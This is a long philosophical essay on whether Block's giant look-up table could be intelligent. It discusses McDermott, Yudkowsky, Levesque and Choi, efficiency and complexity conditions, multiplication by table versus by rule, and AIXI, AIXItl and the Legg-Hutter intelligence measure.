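The bit has disappeared, but the reply to "ask" on the second turn still depends on whether somebody pressed the switch on the first. A third turn would add eight rows, including one for "press, press, ask" with the reply "off". Some people object that a table can't remember anything. According to a comment in the LessWrong thread *I just realised that infinite processing power creates a weird moral dilema*, a system has memory if earlier inputs restrict which entries it can look up later. The lamp table has memory in this sense, although its rows never change and the machine must keep a record of the inputs somewhere.

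McDermott does the same to a model of Aunt Bertha. The model is a loop that reads a remark, uses a store of beliefs to react to it, updates the store and waits for the next remark. A clock stops it after an hour. The compiler makes any random choices in advance, adds a branch for each of the 10³⁶⁷ possible first remarks, and works out the reply and the new beliefs in each branch, so nobody has to compose the replies. It repeats this for each later remark until the hour has run out in every branch. McDermott proves that the result is a long list of conditions equivalent to Block's table. The compiled program no longer needs the store of beliefs. For example, Bertha's belief that her husband is called Herb was one entry in the store, and is now the reply "Herb" in a huge number of rows.

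The compiler would need aeons, but anyone who can imagine the table can hardly complain about that.

McDermott then asks when the program stopped being intelligent. No stage has changed what it can do within the hour, and he finds no plausible point at which it could have lost its mental states. He concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table. He also concludes, more cautiously, that we can't dismiss the table's intelligence "out of hand". The cautious conclusion is enough for his purpose, because Block needs a clearly unintelligent machine.

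McDermott thinks the intuition that looking things up is stupid comes from picturing a clerk with a book. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare the machine to a person who can give square roots only by looking them up in a table, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott answers that nothing in the machine corresponds to this person. An ordinary computer also looks up instructions to run a Java program, and this doesn't tell us whether the program is clever. He is right that the search mechanism needn't understand anything, just as no single neuron needs to. But the table without the search mechanism is only a list, and it is hard to see what would make the two together intelligent if neither works out an answer.

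### When the work was done

It seems fairly natural to say that intelligence is lost only at the end of the conversion, when the program's general instructions disappear. After the compiler has converted the lamp's first turn, the program retrieves its first reply, but it still contains the general instruction for changing m, so it could handle thirty more turns if someone changed the number of repetitions. That instruction disappears only when the compiler converts the last turn. In the model of Aunt Bertha, the general rules for understanding a remark and drawing conclusions from it also survive until the compiler finishes the last branch. A program converted up to the half-hour retrieves its replies for the first thirty minutes and thinks for the other thirty, while the finished table retrieves all of them.

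McDermott describes the table as having the same intelligence as the model and "just a shorter lifespan", and an observer might too. But the table has to stop because it lacks the rules that would let it continue, and many people would have called those rules Aunt Bertha's intelligence. McDermott's best reply is probably that an ability can be real even if it is temporary. That is true, but it matters less if the ability consisted in having the rules.

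The compiler has to work out what the model would reply to each remark, and it does so by carrying out the model's own instructions. Even for the lamp, it had to do the subtraction. McDermott calls the compiler's transformations "perfectly mindless", and the rules for adding and flattening branches are. But if running the model is thinking, as his third rule allows, then a great deal of thinking happens during compilation. The computed table is then a recording of a mind that has acted out every conversation, which is very close to what his second rule forbids.

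A defender of McDermott could say that the tiny actors were pretending to be another person, whereas the model's thoughts are Aunt Bertha's own. The table would then be drawing on its own earlier thinking. People often do this, and a mathematician who recites a proof she found last year gets credit for it. But she gets credit because she found the proof and we expect she could find others, whereas the table found nothing and can't look for anything new.

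Block has an example that fits the table better. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, a trick he learned from a comic book. He plays brilliantly against both, but the grandmasters work out all the moves. The table also contains copied moves, though the model made them in advance and in reply to every possible opponent. So the intelligence was at work when the compiler was running the model, and the rows hold a complete set of its results. Those who measure intelligence by results alone will say that these are enough.

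### What explains the contents

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay about consciousness, Yudkowsky (2008) had already asked where such a table could come from. Philosophers discuss zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but have no experiences, and a body controlled by a giant look-up table seems to be one. Yudkowsky defends his Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle, which holds that if you trace talk about consciousness back to its source, you will generally find something conscious.

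He applies it by asking what accounts for the table's extremely improbable contents. For conversations of twenty remarks, with ten words per remark from a vocabulary of 850, Yudkowsky counts 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries, and nearly every way of filling them produces gibberish. The lamp table shows the problem on a small scale. It has six rows and three possible replies, so a table filled at random has one chance in 3⁶ = 729 of being right. With fourteen rows, the chance is one in 4,782,969. When somebody produces the right table, it is reasonable to ask how they did it, and using the lamp program would be a sufficient explanation.

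Yudkowsky compares the big table, if computed from a description of a human brain, to a mobile phone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person at the other end. He adds that the computation would create "uncounted googols of human beings", most of them driven mad by inputs that make no sense. McDermott's compiler would spend most of its time in much the same way, since most of the remarks a judge could type are nonsense even with a restricted vocabulary. If the table were instead picked from an enormous bin of random ones because it resembled a human being, the source of its talk about consciousness would be whatever did the picking.

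A philosopher can insist that the right table came out of the bin by luck. Yudkowsky replies that the table then comes from the philosopher's own mind, which singled it out from all the others. That explains why we are talking about such a table, but it doesn't show that a mind played any part in the history of the table in the story. Yudkowsky more or less admits this at the end, when he says that a table drawn by genuine chance would not be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

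Two readers of *GAZP vs. GLUT* found difficulties with tracing minds back in this way. One asked why, if the table's consciousness is really in the process that generated it, we shouldn't say the same about any artificial intelligence and the process that generated that. Another pointed out that life began by luck and evolved into conscious beings, so that a mind needn't have a mind behind it. The same difficulties arise for intelligence. They become manageable if we trace the individual replies and stop as soon as we reach something that worked them out. A program with general methods of solving problems works out its replies during the conversation, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. The tables differ from it and from one another:

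| Origin of the table | What worked out the replies | Block's view | McDermott's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write every reply | the writers | unintelligent | disqualified |
| A recording of a mind acting out every conversation | that mind | unintelligent, as an echo | disqualified |
| A compiler applied to a model of a mind | the model, while the compiler runs it | unintelligent | as intelligent as the model |
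| Chance | nothing | unintelligent | possibly intelligent |

The table that arises by chance is awkward for McDermott. He accepts that one could exist, and he describes similar tables, including one that proves or refutes any mathematical conjecture of reasonable length and one that composes symphonies in the style of Mozart. He thinks nearly all chance tables have no mental states, since nearly all of them produce nonsense. But he asks how we could exclude the possibility that a chance table that passed the Turing test is an extremely optimised version of a respectable model of a mind. We can exclude it because nobody optimised the table. If a million rolls of a ten-sided die happened to match the digits of pi, the list would not be an optimised calculation of pi, even though a calculation could have produced the same list.

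It doesn't help McDermott to answer that only a table's contents matter, not its history. If history is irrelevant, we can't call a computed table intelligent because it came from an intelligent model, and his second rule no longer has a purpose either. The view is still a respectable one, and Block's footnote about the cosmic accident commits him to it, at least for his own verdict.

### Whose words are they?

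In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami replies to Block that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour. He takes Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside". He compares the machine to a suitor reciting romantic poetry that may be perfect but that somebody else is whispering to him.

Ben-Yami's explanation works well for a table that people wrote, but less well for a computed one, because no person supplied the words. He could treat the model as the person whispering, which seems fair if the thinking took place while the compiler was running it. But a table that arose by chance would give the same answers with nobody whispering. He would then have to call that table intelligent or find some other fault in its behaviour. He might count the origin of the words as part of linguistic behaviour, but then two machines could give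 the same reply to every possible remark and still behave differently, which few behaviourists would accept.

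## Multiplication by table and by rule

A table of conversations is hard to compare with a mind because nobody has such a table or can write down the rules by which a mind works. Multiplication is an easier case because schoolchildren can state the rule and nobody disputes the answers.

A table of every product of two ten-digit numbers, including those with leading zeros, has 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries. Each product has up to twenty digits, or about 66 bits, so the table takes up about 830 exabytes (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes). To multiply, a machine finds the right row and copies the answer.

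Long multiplication needs only 100 stored products, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9, and some rules for carrying and adding. To find 47 × 86, a pupil recalls that 6 × 7 is 42, writes the 2 and carries the 4. She then recalls that 6 × 4 is 24 and adds the 4 to get 28, so her first line is 282. She multiplies 47 by 8 in the same way to get 376, shifts it one place to the left to make 3,760, and adds the two lines to get 4,042. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 digit products instead of four, but she doesn't have to learn any new ones.

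The rule therefore contains a small table. The computer scientist Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, remarks that we don't reason our way to 8 × 7 = 56. We just learn it, as we learn that V is the Roman numeral for 5. One can also turn the rule into the big table by degrees, because long multiplication works in any base, and a larger base needs more stored products but fewer look-ups:

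| Base | Digits in each number | Stored products | Look-ups per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4 | 1,156 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 10¹⁰ | 4 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1 | 10²⁰ | 1 |

In the last row, a whole ten-digit number counts as one digit, and the stored products are the complete table. A machine with only this table can't multiply eleven-digit numbers, but one that also has the rules for carrying can multiply numbers of any length. The second machine doesn't use those rules for numbers of up to ten digits, so both machines retrieve every such answer in one step.

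### A huge table from a short program

Suppose that somebody uses a program p to fill in a table T for all inputs up to length L. A second program can reproduce the table by listing those inputs, running p on each and writing down the results. It has to contain p, the number L and a short loop, so

K(T) ≤ length of p + K(L) + c

where c covers the loop and does not depend on L. For the table of products, two lines of ordinary code are enough:

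```
for a in range(10**10):
    for b in range(10**10): print(a*b)
```

They take up less than 100 bytes, and writing out the steps of long multiplication instead of using the computer's built-in operation would add perhaps a few hundred more. Like the printed digits of pi, the table takes up far more space than its Kolmogorov complexity.

The same bound applies to McDermott's table of conversations, which a compiler computes from a model of Aunt Bertha. If the model fits into 10¹⁵ bits, Tipler's figure for a brain, the table can be described in that many bits plus a few to state the vocabulary and the time limit. A description this short isn't guaranteed for a table that Block's team writes by hand, unless a program could reproduce the team's choices.

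Every look-up table therefore has a simple mechanism, but only some have simple contents. Kolmogorov complexity also can't distinguish the table of products from the multiplication rule, because it is nearly the same for both. Anyone who wants to exclude the table for being too big has to measure its size as built, with every entry stored.

### Levesque's two books

Levesque counts size in this way in an argument against the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined himself in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. His answers satisfy the people outside, although he understands no Chinese. Some critics reply that Searle and the book together understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the book and still not understand a word. Levesque objects that whether this is true depends on the book.

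Levesque replaces the Chinese messages in Searle's Chinese Room with lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and Searle with a person who can't add. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and after the twentieth number finds the sum printed there. According to Levesque, this person isn't adding, even with the book memorised, any more than someone who phones a friend for the answer. But Book A would have 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at only about 10¹⁰⁰. An abridged edition with 10²⁰ of the entries would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a random list.

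Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10 × 10 table of the sums of single digits and four procedures that build on one another. The first looks up the sum of two digits. The second does this three times to add a digit to a three-digit number. The third repeats the second for a column of twenty digits, and the fourth works through the ten columns from right to left, carrying as it goes. Adding a list of twenty ten-digit numbers this way takes 600 look-ups. Levesque argues that someone who learns Book B by heart has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know that the marks are numbers.

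Levesque also considers a reader with a memory aid that holds the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. A person who uses it to add up the list one number at a time is still adding, but in base 10¹⁰. He concludes that no book that could really exist would let its reader produce the sums without learning to add. Chinese conversation is harder than addition, so he thinks no real book could let its reader fake that either.

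The argument about addition is strong, because hardly anyone believes there is more to adding than following such a procedure. But Searle believes there is more to understanding Chinese than following a procedure, so showing that the procedure can't be a table doesn't refute him. Levesque's argument also supports Block, because if the reader of Book A gets every sum right and still isn't adding, correct answers are not enough. Levesque and Block disagree only about whether an impossible book matters.

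### Should efficiency count?

Other writers have made economy a condition of intelligence. In the 1990s David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that a machine should have to hold its knowledge in compressed form as well as pass the Turing test, since a system that has found the regularities in its data can describe the data more briefly. Shieber, who treats the test as an interactive proof, requires a machine to be able to converse sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the conversation's length. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient" cross-domain optimisation.

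These conditions have to apply to what the machine stores. The table of products is extremely compressible, and its only fault is that it is stored uncompressed.

Shieber's condition concerns growth. The table of products grows exponentially, becoming 100 times larger with each extra digit in the two numbers. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers needs n² digit products, so the work grows only polynomially. Going from ten digits to twenty increases the table from 10²⁰ entries to 10⁴⁰, while the number of digit products the pupil must work out rises from 100 to 400.

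*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains why this difference might matter for minds. If a small, fast (polynomial) program can hold a conversation, we have to explain how, and the natural explanation is that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. A giant table needs no such explanation. On this view, two programs could give exactly the same replies, yet only the polynomial one would have a mind. Aaronson finds this "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to take a position on it.

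It seems less strange if efficiency is only evidence of a mind. A program that fits into a small memory cannot store all its replies, so it probably works them out.

Aaronson uses the table against people, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who say that no computer could pass the Turing test. He assumes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A finite table can list every conversation history up to that length with the right next remark, so some program can pass. Computers could then fail in principle only if every program that passes needed exponentially growing resources, so that the giant table was "essentially the best one can do". Nobody has come close to proving this. If it were true, no computer could meet Shieber's condition.

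Ordinary words, such as "know", sometimes include a condition about how much computation is needed. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and a simple program is certain to find it, but nobody would say that we know which number it is. Aaronson suggests that this is because we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the known prime but not those of the next one.

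Some people on internet forums have suggested that "intelligent" works the same way. They hesitate to call even an extremely powerful look-up table intelligent, and infer that their concept of intelligence already included efficient use of resources. Others would gladly call a table intelligent if it cured cancer. Some reply that the definition needs no separate efficiency condition, because many problems have deadlines that a table on real hardware would miss.

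The hesitation to call a table intelligent is only weak evidence that intelligence requires efficiency, because Block's view also predicts it. A table is wasteful, but it also does no reasoning, and people may object to either. One can separate the two objections by imagining a table that acts on our universe from another where storage is plentiful. At least one person who favoured the efficiency requirement imagined this and still refused to call the table intelligent, which suggests that waste wasn't their only objection.

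It also matters whether one limits running time or size. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a program that is just a huge look-up table as a kind of cheating. The programmer has packed the computation into the code, so the program can answer quickly by routing each question to the right place. A limit on running time alone would therefore favour the table over long multiplication. A limit on size alone would allow a very slow program of 100 bytes or so, which answers every question by computing the products in order, from 0 × 0 onwards, until it reaches the right one. At a billion products a second, it might take more than 3,000 years to give a single answer.

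### Independent outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns economy into a measure. The intelligence density of a system is

I = log₂ N ÷ C

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can give to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of its program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly. Working memory, such as the paper on which a pupil writes, does not count towards C. A system "knows" a subject if N grows without limit as the inputs get longer while C stays the same. Choi estimates C for long multiplication at 800 bits, with 700 for the digit products and 100 for the rules, which gives the following comparison:

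| System | C in bits | log₂ N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of single-digit products | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
| Table of ten-digit products | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 66 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Long multiplication, ten digits | 800 | 66 | 0.08 |
| Long multiplication, 1,000 digits | 800 | 6,644 | 8.3 |

These figures count pairs of inputs, which overstates the number of different products because 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 give the same answer, but this makes little difference to the logarithm. The rough value of 800 bits doesn't matter much either, because the density of a longer version of the rule would start lower but still rise without limit, while the density of ever larger tables falls towards zero.

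Choi also argues that Searle's rulebook can't be a table. The judge may ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs. Each row of a table takes up some space, so a finite book can't have a row for every pair. The book must contain a method that gives correct answers to questions that nobody listed. Choi thinks the same is true of geography, history and any other subject that people can ask endless questions about.

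This argument is sound for a book that can answer every such question, but the Turing test doesn't require such a book. A judge can type only so many digits in an hour. A person asked to multiply two numbers of a thousand digits each would probably refuse, so a machine can also refuse and still pass as a person.

The density still separates a table from a mind when conversations are bounded. For 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, Choi counts 10⁴⁰⁰ stored replies of about 1,300 bits each, which gives the table a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A brain of 10¹⁵ bits with the same range of replies would score about 10⁻¹². But Choi gives a single logic gate 0.25, far more than the brain, because it has two possible outputs and a description of about four bits.

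Choi doesn't conclude that the gate is more intelligent than the brain, because his test for knowing is whether a system's range grows, and the gate's never does. But no system's range can grow without limit in a bounded conversation. If a clock stops the model of Aunt Bertha after an hour, the model fails the growth test along with the table. Choi suggests asking a question outside the range a table could store. This is a good test of whether a system generalises, but it is no longer the bounded test that Block's table was built to pass.

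C must also measure the size of the system as built. Choi defines C as the length of the program and data "required to specify" the system, but two lines of code can specify the whole table of products. If C counted only those lines, the table would score about as well as the rule. Choi avoids this in his calculations by counting every entry in the table.

A program that repeats its input is a harder case. It copies one character at a time until the input ends, and its code might take up 100 bits. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits, and each produces a different output. Nearly all of these outputs are incompressible, and typical ones contain no information about one another. So log₂ N is n, and the density, n/100, grows without limit as n increases. By Choi's definition, the program knows its subject. Its density is eight times that of long multiplication on the same inputs.

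Choi admits that a source of truly random symbols would meet his criterion. He answers that whether such a capacity is directed at anything depends on correctness, which is not part of the measure. This doesn't exclude the echo, which is always correct if the task is to repeat what it receives. He could say that the echo does know how to copy, but that copying isn't much to know. That is reasonable, but then the measure shows only whether a system has a general method, not whether the method takes any intelligence. Block's complaint that his table's processing wasn't rich enough applies to the echo too.

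### Avoiding the explosion or postponing it

Block had already considered a condition about growth in 1981, as the eighth objection in his paper. It came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had responded to an earlier version at a conference in 1978. The objection starts from a remark by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, that intelligence has to "avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". In such an explosion, each further step of a task multiplies the resources it needs, for example by ten. The behaviourist can therefore amend the definition to require that the system produce its sensible replies in a way that averts such an explosion. Dennett told Block that he accepted this version.

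Block answers that adding the new clause gives up behaviourism. The clause is about how the system produces its replies, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. He is right, and the same is true of the conditions of Dowe, Hájek and Shieber. But this is an objection only for someone who wanted to remain a behaviourist.

Block then asks what "averts" means. It could mean that the system postpones the explosion, using methods that need exponentially more resources as tasks get longer, but only on tasks short enough for the resources it has. In that case his machine may count as intelligent, because it or some variant might postpone the explosion for long enough to pass a reasonable test. Or it could mean that the system avoids exponential methods altogether. In that case people may not count as intelligent, because our minds, like many AI programs, may use methods that would explode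 on much longer tasks. For example, a chess program that examines every line of play several moves ahead could not do the same for fifty moves.

The argument that people might not qualify is convincing, but the one about postponement is weaker than it looks. Shieber's estimates imply that a pure table as large as the universe would run out after 37 seconds of conversation, so in our universe it can't postpone the explosion for long enough. Block can still appeal to a universe where matter can store more, and where the table would count as intelligent although it works in the same way. A behaviourist could respond by requiring a system's store to be far smaller than a list of all the replies it can give. The table would fail this test in every universe, because it is such a list. People would pass easily, whatever methods they use, because they can talk for hours with a brain of perhaps 10¹⁵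 bits, while Block puts the number of strings for one hour at 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

Block's remaining objection is that the amendment is ad hoc. If we exclude a counterexample just by adding a clause, he says, we can never be sure that nobody will find another that needs its own clause. He offers one himself, a computer that simulates every particle in your body from its initial position, velocity and charge. Its store is finite and doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer. To continue for a decade instead of an hour, it keeps solving the same equations.

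The comparative condition doesn't exclude this machine either. A human body has roughly 10²⁸ atoms, so a description using 100 bits per atom would take about 10³⁰ bits. That is far less efficient than a brain but still tiny compared with 10¹⁵⁰⁰, so by Choi's standard the machine knows whatever you know.

Block doubts that any computer could do this, so he adds two machines that are closer to being possible, one simulating your neurons and the other your psychology. The second is a robot that contains a description of your mental mechanisms and deduces from it what you would do. To make it seem less like a thinker, he replaces its computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has a manual of your psychology in that language. When somebody asks for your favourite philosopher, the tiny person deduces that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and the robot makes it, but the tiny person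 understands neither the question nor the answer. Block thinks that the robot simulates your thoughts without having them.

If he is right about these machines, no limit on growth will separate intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. But he says only that they are "arguably" unintelligent and that his case is incomplete. In a footnote, he warns that intuitions about such creatures are easy to manipulate. He thinks some systems run by tiny people would be intelligent, but that this one isn't, because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among our mental states.

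The particle machine might pass that test. It could simulate a pupil with pencil and paper and print whatever product she writes down. Its records would then include states that correspond to her recalling 6 × 7 and carrying the 4, and later states would depend on those as they do in her. It could also handle longer numbers if she could. If those steps amount to multiplying when she takes them, it is hard to say why they don't in the machine. The table of ten-digit products has no state that corresponds to the carried 4.

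## AIXI, an optimal agent defined in one equation

Block thought his table unintelligent partly because it applied no general principles of learning and problem solving. AIXI consists almost entirely of such principles. It learns by weighing up every program that could have produced its experience, and it takes the action that those programs, on average, make most rewarding. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. He also thinks that, in theory, a few formulas can capture intelligence, because AIXI "is simple and seems to serve all needs", though he acknowledges that many researchers think intelligence is too complicated for that.

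The 2014 critic complained that a program with unlimited computing power can just try every possible solution. Hutter had already argued that such power makes perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems well enough for a search to begin. He offers AIXI as a definition that covers all these problems.

### The equation

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle k, AIXI performs an action aₖ and then receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. If its life lasts m cycles, it chooses its next action like this:

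```
aₖ = arg max  Σ  max   Σ   …  max  Σ  (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−length of q)
       aₖ     eₖ aₖ₊₁ eₖ₊₁    aₘ   eₘ                 q
```

Hutter warns in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that nobody should expect to fully understand the equation from this one line. The full case for AIXI takes "a whole book and more", according to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). The equation is easier to read from right to left.

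Each q is a program for a universal computer U and represents a candidate environment. Given AIXI's actions, it prints the percepts that would follow. The last sum covers only the programs that reproduce everything AIXI has received so far and then print the imagined future percepts eₖ to eₘ. Each program has a weight of 2^(−length), so each extra bit halves its weight. AIXI therefore gives more weight to simpler explanations, in line with Occam's razor, but keeps every explanation that still fits. Ray Solomonoff proposed this method of prediction in 1964.

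Suppose that the observations so far are 0101 and that only two programs fit them. One is 5 bits long and keeps alternating. The other is 9 bits long and prints 0101 and then only zeros. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the first outweighs the second by 16 to 1. Both output 0 as the fifth digit, but the alternating program outputs 1 as the sixth and the other outputs 0. AIXI therefore assigns a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, to the sixth digit being 1. If it turns out to be 0, the alternating program drops out of the sum, leaving only the 9-bit program.

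AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all the programs it considers, which may not be the best action under the likeliest program. Suppose that it can bet on the sixth digit, and that a correct 1 earns a reward of 0.05 while a correct 0 earns 1. Betting on 1 has an expected reward of 0.05 × 16/17, or about 0.047, and betting on 0 has an expected reward of 1/17, or about 0.059. AIXI therefore bets on 0, even though 1 is far more likely.

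The alternating maxima and sums extend this to longer plans. AIXI averages over percepts, because the environment determines those, and maximises over actions, because it will choose those itself. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom earns 1/32 in the first cycle and 1/64 in the second. If it climbs instead, it earns nothing in the first cycle and 1/4 in the second, when it slides down. An agent that considers only the next reward rests forever, while AIXI compares the two-cycle totals, 3/64 and 1/4, and climbs.

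Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, there are about a million possible futures over ten cycles and 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ over a hundred. For each of them, AIXI has to add up the weights of infinitely many programs.

### A score for policies

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define a measure of intelligence. They collected experts' informal definitions and summarised them as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this summary into an equation, which Legg and Hutter believe captures machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense":

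Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. An environment with a Kolmogorov complexity of 5 bits can therefore add at most 1/32 to the score, and one of 9 bits at most 1/512.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one environment, which has a small weight, and badly in nearly all others, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of observations and actions, with statistics on the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten, this learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise acts at random. The learner fills in the table from its own experience, which makes it very different from Block's table.

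AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it maximises a weighted average of rewards, and the measure is that weighted average. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equation, so the score isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends only on an agent's policy. They define an agent as a function from histories to actions and leave open how it works, so it could be a program that prints the digits of √e or a person pressing buttons. As with optimisation power, a look-up table that copies an agent's policy must get the same score.

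A finite table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI, although it can't hold AIXI's whole policy if AIXI runs forever. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. The table stores AIXI's action for every possible history over the first k steps, and its actions after that are arbitrary. If each reward counts 5% less than the one before, 90 steps are enough to get within 0.01 of AIXI's score. With two possible percepts, the table then needs about 1.2 × 10²⁷ rows.

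Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They reply to Block that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they correctly point out that Block's objection counts against any test that looks only at external behaviour, including most intelligence tests, but this doesn't weaken the objection.

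They also deliberately leave the amount of computation out of their definition. They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition needn't mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computation. And nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The rat example is a good reason not to divide ability by brain size, but a definition could still require a minimum level of efficiency, which both the rat and the human would meet.

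One of Legg and Hutter's own examples causes more trouble. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or no?" each time. Whoever says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent person says yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim person who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive by "dumb luck". Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is likely to succeed given what one knows, whether or not it does succeed. Their measure handles this case by averaging, because saying no at random loses money in most other environments. But it can't detect luck in the policy itself, so a table that matched AIXI's actions by chance would get nearly the top score, although nothing had selected those actions for their likely success.

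*Intelligence*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, presents the measure alongside Yudkowsky's definition, which also counts the resources an agent uses. The two definitions often agree, but they give opposite results for AIXI. It scores highest on the measure, but would seem to incur an unlimited penalty under Yudkowsky's definition because it uses unlimited resources.

### A version that could run

No computer can run AIXI, however large or fast. Adding up the weights requires determining which programs print a given history, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them.

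AIXI is therefore simple to state but not simple in Kolmogorov's sense. Its equation is short, but Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces something, and no program produces AIXI's actions. McDermott's compiler could compute a table from a model of Aunt Bertha because the model was a program. Nobody could do the same for AIXI, because a program that printed its table for every k would compute AIXI.

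Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. AIXItl first generates every string up to some length and keeps those that are valid proofs that a particular program never overestimates its reward. It then discards the programs longer than l bits. In every cycle, it runs each remaining program for t steps and performs the action from the one with the highest estimate.

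Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good, measured by the rewards it can justify, as any program within these limits whose reward estimates have a short enough proof. A program that acts very well but can't justify its estimates may still beat it. Hutter compares running every program to monkeys at typewriters, and says that his contribution is the rule for selecting the best one.

The time for each action is of order t·2ˡ. A 100-bit program is only about a dozen characters long, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, such programs. Even if each needed only one step, a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would take 40,000 years to choose one action. Hutter expects the initial search for proofs to take far longer.

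AIXItl is nonetheless a better example than AIXI for anyone who believes that intelligence is simple. It is a real program, and its length grows only with the logarithm of its limits, so doubling t adds about one bit. Hutter infers that if any program can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl can do so too, apart from the time factor. (Legg has since proved that short computable predictors face a limit of their own.)

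Whether AIXItl is simple depends on whether time counts. In their discussion of practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Leonid Levin's measure Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. They remark that people wouldn't usually call a very short algorithm particularly simple if it took an enormous time to run. They are talking about environments, but one can apply the same measure to agents. A program of l bits that runs for t steps has a Kt of about l + log₂ t. AIXItl is much shorter, but the logarithm of its running time is

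log₂(t·2ˡ) = l + log₂ t

Measured by Kt, AIXItl is at least as complex as the longest program it tries, and the proofs add to that complexity. It replaces l bits of knowledge about how to act with a search through 2ˡ possibilities, which adds as much to Kt as the l bits would.

### The choice of universal computer

The U in AIXI's equation is a universal computer. Choosing a different one changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, and the same is true of the number of mistakes that Solomonoff's method makes in predicting a sequence. Legg and Hutter recognised that the choice could affect their measure of intelligence, but in 2007 they expected it to make little difference for highly intelligent machines.

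Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such protection. Unlike a predictor, which finds out the right answer after every guess, an agent learns only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that another action would have been better.

To exploit this, they choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it, which they call hell. A suitable universal computer has a very short program for this environment, so AIXI assigns it substantial probability from the start. This environment and the normal one produce identical observations as long as AIXI follows the policy, so no amount of experience can make the threat less credible.

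In one version, AIXI assigns the threat a probability of 10/11. Departing from the policy of doing nothing then has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.1 from doing nothing, it will do nothing. If the policy is instead to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will follow it and do worse than random guessing.

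Leike and Hutter conclude that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure, and that any computable policy scores close to the maximum if the computer is chosen to suit it. They call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a choice of computer that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

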